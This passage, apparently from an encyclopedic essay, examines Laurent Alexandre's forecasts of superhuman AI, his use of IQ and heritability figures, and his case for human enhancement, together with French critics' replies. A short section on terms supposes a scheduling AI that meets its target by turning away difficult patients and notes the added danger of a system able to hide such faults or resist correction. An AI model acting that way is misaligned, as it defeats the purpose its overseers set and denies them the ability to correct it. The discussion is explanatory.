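# Laurent Alexandre's warnings about superhuman AI and the French sceptical response

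## Laurent Alexandre and the French debate on AI

Laurent Alexandre, born in 1960, is a French surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist. Since the 2010s, he has argued in his writing and lectures that artificial intelligence (AI) will overtake the human mind, and that people will have to raise their mental abilities to keep a place beside it. In November 2026, he said that AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans in 2027 (Colombain, 2026, *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*).

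Some French scientists, philosophers and commentators have answered that superhuman AI is a fantasy, a sales pitch or a political ideology. The debate also covers how heritable intelligence is, what schools are for, and whether parents should select embryos for ability, so someone can agree with Alexandre on one question and think him badly wrong on another.

### Career

Alexandre qualified as a urologist but did not practise surgery for long. According to *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*, a profile in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, he then studied at Sciences Po, the Paris school of political studies, took an MBA at the business school HEC and finished at ENA, the college that trained France's senior civil servants. He never took up a civil service career. Aspen France's *Laurent Alexandre*, a short speaker's biography, adds neurobiology to his training. Neither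 source lists a degree in computer science, and he came to AI as an essayist and investor.

His fortune came from Doctissimo, a health information website for the general public that he modelled on an American medical site. Atlantico's *Laurent Alexandre* dates its founding to the 1990s, while Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014) dates it to 2000. Both call him the founder, but Aspen France calls him a co-founder. Biographers agree that he sold the site in 2008. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reports that the Lagardère group bought it for 139 million euros. Le Quotidien du Médecin rounds the price up to 140 million and reports that half of it went to him.

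In 2010 Alexandre bought DNAVision, a Belgian DNA-sequencing company, and in 2013 he bought a stake in the business newspaper *La Tribune*. He therefore owned a genomics company when he published his first book on the coming revolution in genomics. That commercial interest is relevant to judging his forecasts, but it does not settle whether they are any good.

The rest of his reputation comes from the media. He wrote a column in the weekly *L'Express*, and Atlantico, a liberal-conservative news site, lists 123 articles on his author page. More than a million people have watched a lecture in which he predicted that people would live for a thousand years, a forecast that *Le Quotidien du Médecin* called a little exaggerated. The same newspaper described him as divisive but listened to, and quoted the geneticist Axel Kahn's complaint that Alexandre praised transhumanism in nearly one article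 a week. In April 2018, Kahn joined some twenty researchers in an opinion piece in *Le Monde* against Alexandre's statements on the heritability of intelligence.

### Books

Six of his books matter here:

- Alexandre's *La mort de la mort* (2011), "The Death of Death", on biotechnology and the prospect of much longer lives.
- *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016), "Do Robots Make Love?", twelve questions on transhumanism, with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier.
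- Alexandre's *La guerre des intelligences* (2017), "The War of Intelligences", on AI, schools and the competition between brains and machines.
- Alexandre's *La guerre des intelligences* (2023), a rewriting of the 2017 book for the age of ChatGPT.
- *Ne faites plus d'études* (2025), "Stop Studying", on learning outside the university, with the essayist Olivier Babeau.
- *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* (2026), "AI, the Last-Chance Presidential Election", on French politics and AI, with a co-author.

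He has also written on cancer. European Scientist's *A conversation with Laurent Alexandre* mentions another of his books, with a title about whether AI will also kill democracy.

Alexandre's subject has changed a good deal over these fifteen years. In 2011 he wrote about the body, covering genomics, stem cells, nanomedicine and a life expectancy that would probably at least double within the century. By 2017 he had turned to schools, with a book that was, according to its subtitle, about how AI would revolutionise education. The 2023 version ran to 473 pages, up from 339, and gave much more room to AI companies. JC Lattès, which published both versions, presented the new one as a book about Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, and his wish to build a superintelligence "at the cost of a dangerous global race". A librarian classified the 2017 version under teaching methods and the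 2023 version under artificial intelligence.

Alexandre's two latest books turn to institutions he considers beyond repair. In *Laurent Alexandre*, an interview about *Ne faites plus d'études*, de Pape summed up his alternative to the university as self-teaching, very short courses and a "choreographic" command of AI systems. In the 2026 interview with Colombain, Alexandre, himself a graduate of ENA, called for dismissing every senior civil servant who does not understand AI.

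Alexandre seldom treats the arrival of a technology as something a society might decide against. In 2011 JC Lattès introduced enhanced humans as a step that people would "inevitably" take, leaving readers to choose among a few options. In 2017 the upheaval in the labour market was presented as inevitable, and readers had to ask how their children could remain competitive. This way of arguing explains much of the irritation he causes, since many of his critics think the decision at stake is whether to accept the technology at all.

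### The setting and the sceptics

The French argument about AI took shape around a few public events. In July 2015, researchers in AI and robotics published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. In March 2018, the mathematician Cédric Villani, then a member of parliament, gave the government a report on a national AI strategy. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the general public was amazed to discover how far AI had come, according to Alternatives économiques' *La concentration du pouvoir est l'un des plus grands risques actuels* (2025). JC Lattès credited the chatbot with 200 million users in a few weeks; analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million after two months. On either figure, most French people could now form a view of AI from their own use, whereas the subject had previously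 belonged to specialists and essayists. Three years later, the economist Axelle Arquié told Alternatives économiques that the largest effects on jobs and the economy were still to come.

Three sceptics come up often in this debate and, unlike Alexandre, all three have spent their careers in computing. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is a computer scientist at Sorbonne Université and a former chair of the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Luc Julia is an engineer who worked on the voice assistant Siri at Apple and later became chief scientific officer of the carmaker Renault. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025.

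### The terms of the debate

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to raise human capacities and lifespan beyond their present biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in a lecture in 1951. Transhumanists want both to repair the body, as a cochlear implant does when it gives a deaf child ordinary hearing, and to enhance it, for example with an implant that would let the child hear ultrasound. CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme*, a hostile account, lists the movement's promises as smart exoskeletons, brain chips, tenfold intellectual powers and, eventually, a fusion of human and computer beyond the reach of ageing and death.

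Sources disagree on whether Alexandre is a transhumanist. CNRS Le Journal calls him a zealous apostle of the movement, while Le Quotidien du Pharmacien calls him only "close to" it. In an interview for Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort*, he distanced himself from transhumanist ideas and called the technology companies "barbarians" who would seize power over medicine, but he still expected them to extend life as far as immortality. JC Lattès had presented his 2011 book as a neutral analysis.

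Part of this disagreement comes from confusing what Alexandre predicts with what he wants. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, he has no doubt that technology will lead to embryo selection, "positive eugenics" (selection in favour of traits that people value) and stronger brains and bodies. At different times he has sounded enthusiastic about these changes, fearful of them, or convinced that nobody can stop them. His recommendations in a given book are therefore a safer guide to his position than the label.

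Alexandre often contrasts weak AI (*IA faible*) with strong AI (*IA forte*). Weak AI performs tasks without awareness. For example, a program can find tumours on a scan without any concept of a patient. Strong AI would have a general mind, and perhaps a will, of its own. Picard (2018), an emeritus professor of neuroradiology in Nancy, reviewed Alexandre's 2017 book *La Guerre des Intelligences* for a medical journal and quoted his picture of an AI "conscious of itself and endowed with free will".

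The contrast conflates generality with consciousness, but a machine could be general without being conscious. A chatbot that drafts contracts, corrects code and explains a diagnosis is already far more general than the tumour finder, whether or not it feels anything.

The term "superintelligence" avoids this difficulty because it refers only to performance. It means AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, whether or not it is conscious. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A system that argued cases better than the best barristers, diagnosed patients better than the best physicians and ran a company better than any chief executive would qualify, even if it were not conscious. Even a good argument that machines will never be conscious is therefore an argument only against strong AI, not against superintelligence.

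The singularity is a predicted point at which AI improves itself so fast that humans can no longer foresee or control what follows. Suppose an AI needs one year to design a better successor, the successor needs six months to design the next, and each generation halves the time again. The intervals add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 years, so in theory an unlimited number of generations arrives within two years. Limits on chip production and electricity supply, or slow experiments, might end this acceleration early. A forecast of superintelligence does not depend on it, since machines could also surpass humans through steady progress.

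Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Trading software that crashes a stock exchange does serious harm, but not existential harm, because people can repair the damage. A system that permanently took over power grids and arsenals would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. For example, a scheduling system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might do so by turning away difficult patients, which follows the instruction but defeats its purpose. A manager will notice and correct this, but the same fault becomes much more dangerous in a system capable enough to hide it or resist correction.

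### Surpassing, losing control, enhancing

These terms make it possible to distinguish three claims that Alexandre and his opponents both tend to conflate: that AI will surpass humans, that AI may escape human control, and that humans should be enhanced.

Alexandre's forecast that AI will surpass humans is about ability, so people can test it by comparing machines with experts on the same work. Some of the evidence that accompanied it was poor. In 2017 the publisher JC Lattès advertised that AI's speed of learning was multiplying by 100 every year. That rate compounds to a factor of 10^20 over a decade, and the publisher gave no unit for checking it. JC Lattès also made the more telling comparison that training an engineer or a radiologist takes thirty years, while training an AI takes a few hours. The forecast could still be right even though the learning-speed figure was unsound.

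The claim that AI may escape human control concerns goals and power, and does not follow from superior ability alone. Picard reports that Alexandre illustrated the threat by reminding his readers that *Homo sapiens* eliminated the Neanderthals, who were also culturally advanced. The comparison assumes that the abler party will act against the weaker one. Sapiens and Neanderthals were animals that hunted over the same land, and each had its own survival at stake. Their history cannot settle the question of alignment, which is whether an AI would have anything like a stake of its own, or would pursue a badly specified goal as stubbornly as if it had one.

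A program can also escape human control without being superintelligent. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a "worm", a self-copying program, that spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended. It had virtually no intelligence, but it was out of his control within hours. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible may therefore still have reason to worry about control, just as signatories of the 2015 letter could worry about autonomous weapons far less intelligent than any soldier.

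The claim that humans should be enhanced is a recommendation, and it needs premises about biology and ethics that no benchmark of machine performance can supply. It does not depend on AI, since the enhanced humans of *La mort de la mort* result from medicine and the wish for a longer life. The prospect of superior machines also does not lead directly to enhancement. JC Lattès offered readers of the 2017 book a choice between a biological "upgrade" that leaves us human, a merger with AI as cyborgs, and a ban or strict limits on AI. Readers who choose the limits can fully share Alexandre's alarm and still reject enhancement.

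Confusing Alexandre's forecast about AI with his case for human enhancement harms both sides of the debate. If a biologist shows that nobody knows how to engineer a cleverer child, that weakens the case for enhancement but has no bearing on what computers will do. When a machine outperforms professors, it supports Alexandre's forecast without justifying the selection of embryos.

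## Intelligence as a single scale: the argument of La guerre des intelligences

Alexandre does not set out the argument of *La guerre des intelligences* in steps. It is a polemical book with a great many examples, and readers have to find the thread themselves. From the 2017 book, its reviews and his later articles and interviews, the argument comes out roughly like this:

1. Intelligence gave humans their dominance over the rest of nature.
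2. Tests can measure intelligence, and IQ is a good enough measure of it.
3. People's differences in intelligence come largely from their genes.
4. Those differences decide people's chances in life.
5. Machines now supply intelligence at almost no cost, and they improve faster than schools can teach.
6. Machines will therefore outclass human minds.

Alexandre needs the claims about genes and life chances to rule out the possibility that people could keep pace with machines simply by studying, which they might do if good schools could make everybody much cleverer. The claims don't show that machines will get better.

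### Intelligence and human dominance

Picard, the neuroradiologist who reviewed the 2017 book, quotes its opening lines, where Alexandre describes intelligence as the means Darwinian evolution gave humanity to survive in the wild. Alexandre writes that we now dominate both the world and matter thanks to it.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and spent nearly all of them in small bands of foragers, with brains much like ours. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that humans became dominant through culture, as many people of ordinary intelligence copied, corrected and passed on techniques that none of them could have invented alone. A clever person stranded in the Arctic with nobody to copy does not survive long. On this account, Alexandre credits the individual brain with too much.

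The premise survives in a modified form, because learning from others is itself a mental ability, and chimpanzees have much less of it. A language model trained on a large share of the world's text also draws on the same accumulated knowledge, so Henrich's account may even make the machine look better placed than Alexandre's does.

### What an IQ score measures

Alexandre admits that everyone uses the word "intelligence" without being able to define it precisely. His working definition, in Picard's summary, is the ability to sort the available information, pick out what is relevant and connect it. He also admits that IQ is a rather poor measure of intelligence, but he relies on it for much of the book.

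The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test to find children who were falling behind. William Stern proposed a quotient, which divides a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplies by 100. A ten-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old scores 12/10 × 100 = 120. The ratio does not work for adults, since a 40-year-old does not reason twice as well as a 20-year-old. Psychologists therefore replaced it with a rank. Franck Ramus, a CNRS research director who studies cognitive development at the École normale supérieure in Paris, describes the modern score in *Declining global IQ* as a person's position within a population of the same age and nationality.

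The tester works out how many standard deviations, *z*, a person's result lies from the group's average, and computes IQ = 100 + 15*z*. Test publishers recalibrate about every ten years, which puts the average back at 100. The bell curve then fixes how rare each score is:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
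| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
| 155 | 3.67 | about 1 in 8,100 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 31,600 |
| 195 | 6.33 | about 1 in 8 billion |

An IQ of 140 is therefore not twice an IQ of 70, any more than the runner who finishes tenth is twice as fast as the one who finishes twentieth. A score of about 195 corresponds to one person in 8 billion, roughly the world's population, so higher scores have no human population to refer to. Scores become guesswork much earlier, because a calibration sample of 2,000 people would contain, on average, only 0.25 people above 155.

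Many people object that no single number can represent something as varied as intelligence. Le Blob's *Defining and measuring intelligence* mentions the usual alternative, the theory of multiple intelligences, which is popular in education. Psychologists who defend IQ reply that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as vocabulary and abstract puzzles. They call the common element the general factor, or *g*, and a good IQ test mainly estimates it.

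The philosopher Catherine Malabou makes a different criticism, which Fournier reports in *L'intelligence, toujours artificielle*, a review of her 2017 book. She argues that psychology set out to measure intelligence when it should have tried to explain what it consists of. IQ can still be useful for comparing people, just as temperature measurements were useful long before there was a good theory of heat. But the lack of an explanation matters a great deal for machines, because without knowing why human abilities correlate, we can't assume that a machine's will.

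Alexandre calls intelligence "the mother of all inequalities" and cites a 14-year gap in life expectancy between people with a low IQ and people with a very high one. More intelligent people may live longer because they look after their health and money better, but poverty and illness in childhood could also lower IQ and shorten life without one causing the other. Alexandre himself gives an example when he writes that installing latrines would raise a population's IQ as surely as schooling, by reducing infections that harm children's brains. Test scores do predict later earnings and health to some extent, even among people from similar homes. This partly supports his argument, but falls far short of showing that intelligence decides people's life chances.

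### Heritability

Alexandre's estimate of genetic influence on intelligence has varied. In 2017 he said that DNA determined at least 50% of our intelligence, and he considered what happened before birth so important that he called school an obsolete technology. In a column the following spring, which CIFPR's *ARMÉNIE 24 AVRIL, anniversaire de la mise à feu et à sang* reprints, he attributed nearly two-thirds of intellectual differences to genetics. In a 2023 article for Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he put the share at more than 50% for intelligence and 64% for reading ability. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin more loosely that intelligence is "fairly strongly" genetic in origin, and used this to predict that parents will select embryos for it. His main authority is Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist at King's College London.

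Percentages of this kind are heritabilities. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that goes with genetic differences between its members:

*h*² = genetic variance / total variance

Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share virtually all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins' IQs correlate at 0.80 and fraternal twins' at 0.55, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 2 × (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.50. The home and school that twins share would account for another 0.30, and the remaining 0.20 would cover everything that makes identical twins differ, including errors in the test. Critics dispute the method's assumption that parents and teachers do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect IQ.

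Heritability, the share of a trait's variation in a population that comes from genetic differences, is easy to confuse with heredity. Humans have two legs because of their genes, yet the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero, since nearly all the variation comes from accidents. Likewise, a heritability of 50% for intelligence would not mean that any person's intelligence is "50% DNA". In *L'héritabilité*, de Vienne complains that people regularly invoke heritability for human behaviour and IQ, most often quite wrongly, to justify eugenicist or racist theses.

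The figures also allow for large differences between people with the same genes. Alexandre attributes 64% of differences in reading to genes, and comments that family, school, effort and chance explain only about a third. But these are shares of variance, which is in squared units, so the standard deviation due to those other factors is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6, of the total. On a scale like that of IQ, with a standard deviation of 15, people with identical genes but unrelated upbringings would still vary with a standard deviation of 9 points. Two such people picked at random would differ by about 10 points on average, a gap that any parent or teacher would notice.

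High heritability does not show that school is useless either. If every child in France attended an identical school, schools would explain none of the differences between pupils, and heritability would rise, but the children would still have learned to read at school. Heritable traits can also have cheap remedies, such as glasses for short-sightedness.

French researchers in genetics, neurobiology and the history and sociology of science went further in *Le Monde*, writing that research had not identified any genetic variant, apart from harmful anomalies, that undoubtedly causes cognitive differences through a strictly biological chain. Biopolitical Times' *French scientists call for stop to "fake news" about genetics and intelligence* translates part of their statement.

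Alexandre can fairly reply that a twin study can show that genes matter without showing which ones, much as breeders improved cattle before anyone knew about DNA. Geneticists have also made progress in identifying them. According to an article on Amnesty International's site, some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, come from a fault in one gene. For intelligence or success at school, researchers instead search the whole genome for markers that are slightly more common in, for example, people who studied for longer, and add these up into a "polygenic score". The Harvard geneticist David Reich, whose *New York Times* essay CIFPR prints below Alexandre's column, describes a study of more than 400,000 people that found 74 such variants for years of education.

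Reich adds that nobody yet knew how these variants work. In Iceland they also led people to have children later, so some of them may lengthen education without affecting intelligence. The researchers in *Le Monde* were therefore right that the causal chain had not been established. Alexandre was still right to insist on a genetic contribution, which exists even though its mechanism was unknown.

Some evidence also supports his complaint that the French treat IQ as a taboo. *Do French media miseducate the public about intelligence research?* (Delhez, 2021) examined French press articles from 1992 to 2020. A substantial proportion of those on the genetics of intelligence contradicted mainstream research, and science magazines did worse than national newspapers. Alexandre attributes the taboo, without offering evidence, to an unconscious wish among intellectual elites to keep their monopoly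 on intelligence.

### IQ and countries

Picard reports that in the 2017 book Alexandre claimed the average IQ in Singapore and Hong Kong was 10 points higher than in France. Alexandre said it was suicidal for politicians to stay silent about the evolution of IQ. Such IQ comparisons have contributed to his poor reputation among people who might otherwise share his worries about AI.

The fact that intelligence is 50% or 60% heritable does not mean that about half of a gap between two countries is genetic, though readers can easily draw that conclusion. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave an example that explains why. A gardener takes two handfuls of seed from the same sack and sows one in rich soil and the other in poor soil. Within each plot every plant gets the same treatment, so all the differences in height are genetic and heritability is 100%. But the difference in average height between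 the plots comes entirely from the soil.

Ramus and his interviewer cite a 2023 analysis of 300,000 people in 72 countries, which found that IQ scores rose by 2.4 points a decade between 1948 and 1985 and by 1.8 points a decade from 1986 to 2020. That adds up to about 15 points, or one standard deviation, in 72 years. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect and attribute it to better nutrition, health care and education. Genes cannot have changed so quickly. A gap of 10 points between two countries is smaller than the rise in many populations over time, and it needs no genetic explanation.

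Ramus responded in a 2019 post to the world IQ map, a favourite of far-right websites. According to a social media user's note preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2023), the post pointed to environmental causes such as years of schooling and nutrition. In Cato Unbound's *Race and IQ* (2007), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer argues that the important questions about genes and racial differences in ability are theoretical and philosophical, so collecting more test scores will not settle them. He also argues that proponents of race science deserve much of the disapproval they get.

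Alexandre does not defend genetic explanations of group differences. Reich had argued that scientists should openly discuss average genetic differences between populations, since silence leaves the subject to racists. Alexandre replied in his column that he was "fiercely opposed" to such discussion, because racists would use any comparison of IQ by "race". He wrote that scientists must, as an exception, put the principle that all human groups are equal before scientific truth.

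This clears him of one possible charge, but it is an odd defence because it implies that research would reveal an embarrassing truth. Reich did not claim to know of any such truth. He thought that whatever people currently believe about genetic differences between populations is probably wrong, and he had joined 138 other geneticists in writing that there is no genetic evidence for the racist stereotypes in a popular book on the subject. Lewontin's seed analogy would have given Alexandre a better defence than a request for silence. His position is also hard to reconcile with his own league table, because readers who see Singapore placed above France will look for an explanation, and he repeatedly offers genetic ones in the rest of the book.

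### The alleged fall of French IQ

In 2015 Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn reported that French IQ had fallen by 3.8 points between 1999 and 2008–9. According to Thompson (2015), a psychologist sympathetic to their conclusion, the data came from the French publishers of the WAIS, the standard intelligence test for adults. While calibrating a new edition, they gave 79 people aged 30 to 63 both the new test and the old one, whose norms dated from 1999. Each score is a rank within a population, so the two results compared each person with the French of 2008–9 and with the French of 1999. If the French had become cleverer, these people should have scored higher by the old norms than by the new ones. They scored lower, so Dutton and Lynn concluded that the French had become less intelligent.

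Ramus says the idea of a general decline is popular because it seems to confirm people's existing worries, from screens to bad schools. His interviewer mentions the French study's sample of 79 people as a weakness, but the small sample matters less than it might seem because each person took both editions of the test. If scores on the two editions correlate at 0.9, the gap between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 6.7 points. Averaged over 79 people, that gives a standard error of about 0.75, so a gap of 3.8 points is well beyond chance.

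Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, reanalysed the same data and found a significant decline only on the subtests that mainly assess cultural knowledge. A second study gave the same result, with constant performance on the other subtests. In the five subtests where scores had declined, about a quarter of the questions were significantly harder for the recent sample than for people of equal ability in the original one. The size of a subtest's decline correlated at 0.95 with how much the subtest depended on culture.

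So the old test was outdated. If a vocabulary question from 1999 uses a word that newspapers have since dropped, adults ten years later will miss it more often, and their lower scores will be read as lower intelligence. Gonthier and his co-authors found no evidence of a negative Flynn effect in France. *L'évolution de l'intelligence humaine*, a conference summary (Gonthier, 2023), reports two original studies of the past two decades that show no decline in average intelligence, though they raise other questions about education.

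Michael Woodley and Curtis Dunkel had meanwhile proposed a biological explanation. Thompson reports that they tested whether scores had fallen most on the subtests that best reflect *g*, a pattern they took as a sign of biological causes. The correlation was 0.38, or 0.833 after they corrected for several sources of error. With only about nine subtests, a raw correlation of 0.38 is compatible with anything from roughly −0.4 to +0.8. Vocabulary and general knowledge also tend to reflect *g* strongly, so a test with outdated cultural questions could produce the same pattern. Even by Woodley's own estimates, genetic change through differences in fertility and migration would account for about 1.5 points per decade, or 38% of the supposed fall.

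According to Picard, Alexandre wrote that average French IQ had fallen by 4 points between 1990 and 2009. Either Alexandre or his reviewer has the starting date wrong, which makes a fall over one decade look like a fall over two. In 2017 Alexandre could not have known about the 2021 reanalysis, but a critique of this kind of Wechsler-test research had been published in 2016. His 2023 article for Revue Politique et Parlementaire covers many of the same topics as the book but does not mention the fall in IQ.

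He was not the only one to believe it. Bastien Lachaud, a left-wing member of parliament, asked the prime minister about it in a written question, *Politique de l'intelligence*, which treats the fall in France and several other countries as an observed fact.

The claim also conflicted with what Alexandre had just told his readers, that almost everything is settled before birth. A drop of 4 points in ten years, had it been real, would have been much too fast for genetic change to explain. It would have shown that something in the French environment could shift the whole country's score within a decade.

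### Cheap machines and slow schools

Alexandre states the economic premise most sharply in the 2023 version of the book. In the news service Agence Europe's translation, he writes that AI "is becoming virtually free of charge", while biological intelligence is rare, limited, slow to produce and extremely expensive. In his article of the same year, he repeats his comparison between the thirty years it takes to produce an engineer and the few hours it takes to produce an AI.

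The thirty years it takes to train an engineer and the few hours it takes to train an AI measure different things. The first figure includes early childhood, while the second leaves out the time spent building the data centre, the months of work on a large model and the centuries of writing the model learned from, by people who mostly went to school.

The hours and the thirty years are a bad comparison, but the difference in cost that Alexandre wants to illustrate is real, because a trained model can be copied. Suppose a company spends 100 million euros on training a model and 100 million people use it. Training then costs one euro per user, and the electricity for each answer is extra. A school cannot spread its costs in this way, because each pupil has to start from the beginning, so the difference grows with every additional user of the model.

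His figures for the speed of improvement are weaker. He cites the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA for the forecast that AI will be a million times more powerful than ChatGPT within ten years, and Sam Altman for the forecast that the amount of intelligence on Earth will double every eighteen months. The first forecast means multiplying by about four every year, while the second gives a factor of only about 100 over ten years. They presumably concern different quantities, but Alexandre puts them side by side without saying what either one measures. Agence Europe's reviewer complained that the book often relies on a compilation of insufficient or inadequate data. His examples were climate change and historical violence, but the criticism also applies to these forecasts.

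Alexandre can cite a proper evaluation to support his claim that schools cannot keep up. France halved the size of first-year primary classes in its most disadvantaged areas. The 2023 article reports gains of 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics. The share of pupils in very great difficulty fell from 40% to 37% in French and from 40% to 34% in mathematics. On an IQ-like scale, the gains would be about one point in French and two in mathematics, at what he calls an enormous cost.

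One reform in one year of school is weak evidence that no teaching method will ever do better, and the Flynn effect shows that large gains are possible over decades. But at around two points a decade, a population needs most of a lifetime to gain what software may gain from one release to the next, if the two could be measured on one scale. In his later interview with de Pape, Alexandre adds that knowledge now goes out of date so quickly that a diploma no longer guarantees an income.

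### A machine with an IQ of 155

Alexandre puts human and machine intelligence on one scale. He writes in Revue Politique et Parlementaire that in April 2023 GPT-4 had a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.989% of French people, and that ChatGPT's IQ was rising by 3 points a month. The article gives no source for the score or the rate of increase. The percentage is about right for a score of 155, since 99.988% of people fall below it on the bell curve.

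At this monthly gain, a machine starting from 155 would take a little over 13 months to reach 195, so by the summer of 2024 ChatGPT would have had a score that no living person could be expected to reach. By December 2026 it would have had an IQ of 287, which corresponds to one person in about 10^35, but only about 10^11 humans have ever lived. Such a score has no meaning, because an IQ is a rank and there is nobody left to rank the machine against.

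The figure of 155 is itself problematic, because testers compare a person with others of the same age, and GPT-4 has no age. The score also covers only verbal ability. Vocabulary is a good sign of general ability in humans because a person meets rare words a few times at most, and has to infer and remember what they mean. A model trained on billions of pages has met those words thousands of times, so its vocabulary is poor evidence that it reasons well, though it may still do so.

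In the French reanalysis, ten years of cultural change had made a quarter of the questions in some subtests unfair to French adults. Larivée (2017), in *Mieux vaut être riche et intelligent que pauvre et malade*, defends intelligence tests against the charge of cultural bias, and he may well be right about people who grew up in the same place and period. But the differences in learning between a French adult and a language model are far greater, and nobody has shown that a given score means the same thing for both.

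Alexandre seems partly aware of the difficulty. Picard mentions that Alexandre would like to see a "QCIA", a quotient of complementarity with artificial intelligence, which would measure how well a person works alongside AI. That is a more sensible idea than a machine IQ. Yet Alexandre also warns that the minimum IQ a human needs to stay competitive with AI could rise steeply from the 2030s, which again relies on a single scale.

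### Comparing performance on tasks

People and machines can still be compared without IQ or a general theory of intelligence. Researchers can give both the same task and the same information, and have someone mark the results without knowing which came from the machine. They can then report how often the machine does better, how serious its mistakes are and what each result costs.

Fournier mentions two comparisons of this kind that made news in 2017. AlphaGo Zero could beat the world champion at Go, and a program called Todai did better than 80% of candidates in the University of Tokyo entrance examination. Both results are clear as statements about Go and about an examination. Converted into IQ, the examination result would be about 113 relative to those candidates, while the Go program would be above the top of the scale, even though it could not have read a single examination question.

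Task comparisons also still work after machines have passed the best humans. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating, *d*, into an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. The formula works just as well between two programs that no human can beat, because it requires only opponents and results, not a population of humans. Elo ratings therefore give "far above the best human" an exact meaning, which an IQ of 287 cannot do.

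This preserves the part of Alexandre's argument that matters most for jobs. Employers pay for drawings, diagnoses and contracts, so a machine that delivers these better and more cheaply puts pressure on the people who used to deliver them, whatever its IQ. Some of his own examples already have this form. In one about orthodontics, which Picard repeats, an assistant takes a digital impression of the teeth and a system generates some fifteen aligners in a few minutes. His forecast that orthodontists will have disappeared by 2030 depends on how much of their work this process covers, which people can check.

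Critics of the final step, the claim that machines will outclass human minds, often target the more dramatic idea of a technological singularity. In *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, published in February 2026, Leroux and Larivée argue that the singularity only appears scientific. They compare its supporters to people who present pseudoscience in scientific language. Larivée, a psychologist, also defends IQ tests, so one can accept Alexandre's premises about human intelligence without accepting his conclusion about machines.

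Their criticism fits some of his numbers well, including the 3 points a month. It is much weaker against the version about tasks, which does not depend on a singularity. The list of tasks that people still do better than AI can shrink gradually, and it has shrunk much further since GPT-4.

A list of tasks also has gaps, because it works best where people agree on what a good result is, as with a game of Go or a tumour that a biopsy later confirms. Two competent judges can disagree about child custody in the same family, and no later test will prove either right. A machine can write a third judgment, perhaps a better argued one, but there is no agreed score for ranking it above theirs.

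## Human enhancement as the answer to superior machines

In *La guerre des intelligences* (2017), Alexandre predicted that by 2035 people who wanted to keep up with AI would have two options, "biological eugenics or electronic neuroaugmentation", which they could combine. A review of the book on the news site Worldcrunch explains the first as selecting and improving embryos to produce babies with very high IQs, and the second as brain implants that change what a person knows. In a milder stage before both, teachers would use brain science and AI to fit lessons to each pupil.

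His later writing sets later dates. In Revue Politique et Parlementaire he expects education to become a "branch of medicine" from 2040, and schooling to begin before birth, when parents select an embryo. The school of 2050, he writes, will have to make every child as intelligent as ChatGPT. He had just put ChatGPT's IQ at 155, so the average child would have to gain 55 points in 27 years. Agence Europe's reviewer thought that Alexandre, in the 2023 version of the book, seemed to prefer genetic selection to implants, at least for the moment.

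The Worldcrunch reviewer thought Alexandre denounced the plans of Californian transhumanists more than he endorsed them, and his 2017 book ends with a letter warning his children against "deadly utopias". But in his own op-ed, also translated by Worldcrunch, Alexandre recommends enhancement, writing that humans will have "no choice" but to raise their brain capacities radically if they are to compete with AI.

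### Teaching fitted to the brain

Alexandre compares today's teachers, who don't examine a pupil's brain before a lesson, with the surgeons of 1860, who operated without washing their hands. In *IA and Education*, the Arabic translation of a 2019 article, Alexandre (2024) wants schools to work like teaching hospitals. Researchers would run trials of teaching methods, neuroscientists would join the staff, and AI would find the best way to teach each child.

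Some of this has already happened without the brain science. In 2025, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank reported on a trial in Nigeria in which pupils worked with a chatbot after school for six weeks under a teacher's guidance. The trial used no brain scans or genetic data, and the pupils finished 0.31 standard deviations ahead of a control group on a test of English, AI and digital skills. A teacher can also find out how well a child reads by listening for ten minutes, while a genetic score predicts this only weakly.

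Alexandre does not expect teaching to be enough, because he thinks there are limits to how much the brain can change. Otherwise, he writes, the workers of the Gad abattoir, a Breton plant whose closure made national news, could have retrained as data scientists or nuclear physicists. But these were adults who lost their jobs in mid-career, often with a mortgage and no savings, so their case is poor evidence about what a six-year-old could learn with better teaching.

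### Choosing an embryo

Embryo selection begins with ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors collect eggs, fertilise them and let the embryos grow for about five days. A laboratory takes a few cells from each one, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score for intelligence or education. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The procedure adds no new genes, so the parents can only choose among the gene combinations in their own embryos.

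The expected gain, compared with an average embryo from the same couple, is:

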